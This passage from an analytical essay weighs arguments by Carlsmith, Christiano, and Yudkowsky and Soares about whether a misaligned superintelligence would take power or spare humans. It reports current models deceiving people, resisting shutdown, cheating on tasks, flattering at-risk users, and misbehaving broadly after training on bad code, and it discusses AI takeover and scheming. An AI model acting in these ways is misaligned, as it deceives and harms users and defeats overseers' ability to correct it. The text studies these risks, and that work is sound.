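A slight concern for people could also take the form of a rule, such as never killing anyone without a very good reason. If Christiano is right about how little an AI would give up by sparing people, the rule would need very little weight to stop an AI in full control from killing them. It would need far more weight while the AI was still fighting for control, when killing people might decide whether it won.

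### Whether anything has to be extreme

Carlsmith agrees with the pessimists that a slightly wrong set of long-term goals, pursued with extreme force, would produce a world that people consider almost worthless, at least if the AI gives no real weight to exactly the right goals. But he argues that developers don't need to build such an AI. They could build systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them or shut them down, and then use these systems to help make later ones safe.

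This is an objection to step 2. It reduces the chance that we will ever depend on an AI's slight care, but it isn't a reason to expect slight care to save us if we do. Carlsmith also thinks the argument about slightly wrong goals may prove too much, because people's values differ too, and the same reasoning seems to predict that either of two people, given unlimited power, would create a world the other found nearly worthless. The pessimists can answer that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other, and Carlsmith agrees that this difference is important.

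Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* that nearly all of a superintelligence's choices would be extreme, because it would have options that no human or AI had ever had. Nearly all the food in a modern shop would likewise have been extreme to our ancestors. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that a system that optimizes for only some variables often pushes the rest to extreme values.

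Suppose an AI divides 100 hectares among houses, farms and parks for a human settlement. If its score is 3 points per hectare of housing and 2 per hectare of farmland, the best plan is 100 hectares of houses and no food. A more sensible score would have diminishing returns, such as the square root of the housing area plus the square root of the farmland area. The best plan is then 50 hectares of each. But diminishing returns protect only the things the AI already values, so the settlement still has no parks, which take up land and add nothing to the score.

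Carlsmith replies that the important question is how far an AI moves from familiar conditions in practice. Developers could test a system at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more freedom, rather than letting it become more intelligent and more powerful at the same time. At Carlsmith's December 2025 talk on the essay, a questioner doubted this would be possible if AIs were rapidly inventing new kinds of AI under competitive pressure. Carlsmith agreed that a completely new design would be a good reason to worry that earlier safety methods might stop working.

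Carlsmith also disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's account of why an AI would seize power. They argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it could always satisfy further with more resources. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but other considerations may outweigh it unless the AI would lose almost nothing by taking over. Christiano's argument has the same structure, since a tiny amount of kindness decides the matter only if the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing us. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments because small preferences decide what an AI does when it has little to lose by acting on them should take the other seriously too.

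### What current models could show

Current models provide some evidence about what AIs come to want. In his talk, Carlsmith said that nobody had yet seen a model reason that it was an alien, that its ideal world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore scheme to take over. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognizable reasons such as being helpful, completing a task or surviving. He thinks this counts against the book's account, because models already seemed nearly capable of such scheming.

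Carlsmith also argues that people who treat Sydney, the erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard should count the rarity of similar cases since then as evidence that it is easier than they feared. This is fair, though a model's written reasoning can be hard to interpret. In transcripts from a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, a model deciding whether to cheat on a task kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". Carlsmith says the transcripts give him the impression of a strange, alien mind.

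Another finding suggests that human concepts do shape models' motivations. When researchers trained models to write bad code, the models began to behave badly in other ways too, as though they had adopted the character of someone who writes such code. This supports Carlsmith's point about concepts, but it is hardly reassuring, because human writing also contains many villains whose character a model could adopt.

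Both sides cite flattery. In 2025 the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said that models flattered users, including some at risk of psychosis, because they had learned to do whatever earns approval instead of what helps people. The defence of the dog comparison is that developers had rewarded models for pleasing users, so they got roughly what they trained for. Developers could test these explanations by penalizing flattery thoroughly and seeing what replaces it. The result would favour Carlsmith if models became more honest with users in situations unlike those in training, and the supplement if they found a subtler way to win approval.

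The 2026 study of what language models prefer is the closest anyone has come to testing step 3. It supports the pessimists on images, but the models may have misread the static. Researchers could check this by telling a model how they made the picture and asking it to choose again.

A more direct experiment would test a model's choices about people. Researchers could let a model choose between helping an existing user who is moderately content, replacing her with a happier copy, and running many simulated users that each need little compute. They could then search harder and harder for substitutes that the model might prefer. If it kept choosing the existing user, even over substitutes optimized by gradient search to make it switch, step 3 would look doubtful for that model. If it switched to a substitute and kept that choice after reading an accurate description of both options, Soares would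 have much better evidence than a gull or an image classifier can provide. Deliberate deception by the model would spoil the experiment, and Carlsmith says that developers need to rule this out separately before they can trust such results.
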